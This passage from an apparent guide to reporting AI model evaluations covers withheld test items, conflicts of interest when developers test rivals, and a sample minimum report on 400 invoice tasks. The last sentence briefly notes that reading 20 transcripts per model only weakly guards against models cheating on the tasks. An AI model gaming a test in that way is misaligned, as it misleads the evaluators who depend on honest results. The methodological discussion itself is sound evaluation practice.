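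A notice of withheld material should state how much is withheld, why, and how this affects readers. For the invoice test, it could read: "We publish 20 of the 400 tasks and withhold the rest to keep them out of training data. Readers can check our calculations from the item-level scores, but cannot check how we graded the withheld tasks." ISED believes withholding a small part of a test does little to prevent contamination, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

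None of these reasons justifies leaving out a score. If the developer of a fourth model objected to its result, the evaluator should at least report that a fourth model was tested and explain why its result is missing.

### Developers that test their rivals

ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer of the tested model, so that readers can decide whether they need further independent tests. In a launch table, the company is testing its own product in one column and a competitor's in the next, so a single label such as "internal evaluation" hides the difference in that relationship.

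An evaluator may have less obvious interests than ownership. It may depend on a developer for free credits, early access or future contracts, or may have given the developer the right to approve the text, as METR did with OpenAI. The report should list such arrangements for every model and say where there were none, so that readers know, for example, that P's developer provided free credits and Q's didn't.

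Disclosing that a developer tested its own model against a rival's tells readers about a possible bias but doesn't remove it. The developer knows which settings suit its own model and may have to guess at the rival's, so it can disadvantage the rival without intending to. It can reduce this risk by asking the rival to propose settings before the run and by publishing item-level results for all models, so that a rival that disagrees with the outcome can point to particular tasks. I would give more weight to a developer's test under those conditions than to an independent test without logs, because other people can check the developer's test for mistakes.

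### A minimum report for a small team

Some evidence supports the objection that full reporting takes too much work. Reuel and colleagues observe that people have been slow to adopt forms that evaluators must fill in by hand, because the forms repeat work already done for other documents. The Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to set priorities, but leaves open which practices should come first. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, so a firm choosing invoice software needn't report as much as an institute that tests whether models can help with weapons.

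I suggest giving priority to recording information that nobody can recover later. An analyst can recalculate an interval next year, but can't find out which version of a hosted model answered in September unless someone recorded it. Evaluation software can save versions, settings and item-level results automatically, so recording them takes little extra work. Most of the remaining expense comes from further runs, human grading and reading transcripts, and a small team can do less of these if it makes narrower claims.

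For the invoice tasks, the minimum version fits in a few lines:

> We tested models P (version of 11 August 2026), Q (30 July) and R (open weights, hosted by provider V) on 400 invoice tasks, once each, from 3 to 6 September. All three used harness H 2.3 and at most 200,000 tokens per task, but R had a lower output limit, which it reached in 10 trials. P passed 312 tasks, Q 304 and R 268. We counted refusals (2 by P, 14 by Q and 1 by R) as failures. If we exclude them, Q is slightly ahead of P. The paired difference between P and Q is 2.0 points (−1.9 to 5.9), so we do not rank them. Both passed significantly more tasks than R. All the invoices are in English and come from one firm. A program graded the trials, and we read 20 transcripts per model. P's developer gave us free credits, and we paid for Q and R. The developer did not see this report before publication. The manifest, the item-level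 scores and 20 sample tasks are in the attached folder. We withhold the other 380 tasks to keep them out of training data.

This version omits the falsification scenarios and P's run in its developer's harness, so it can't support claims about behaviour or P's best performance. Checking 20 transcripts per model is also only a weak safeguard against cheating.
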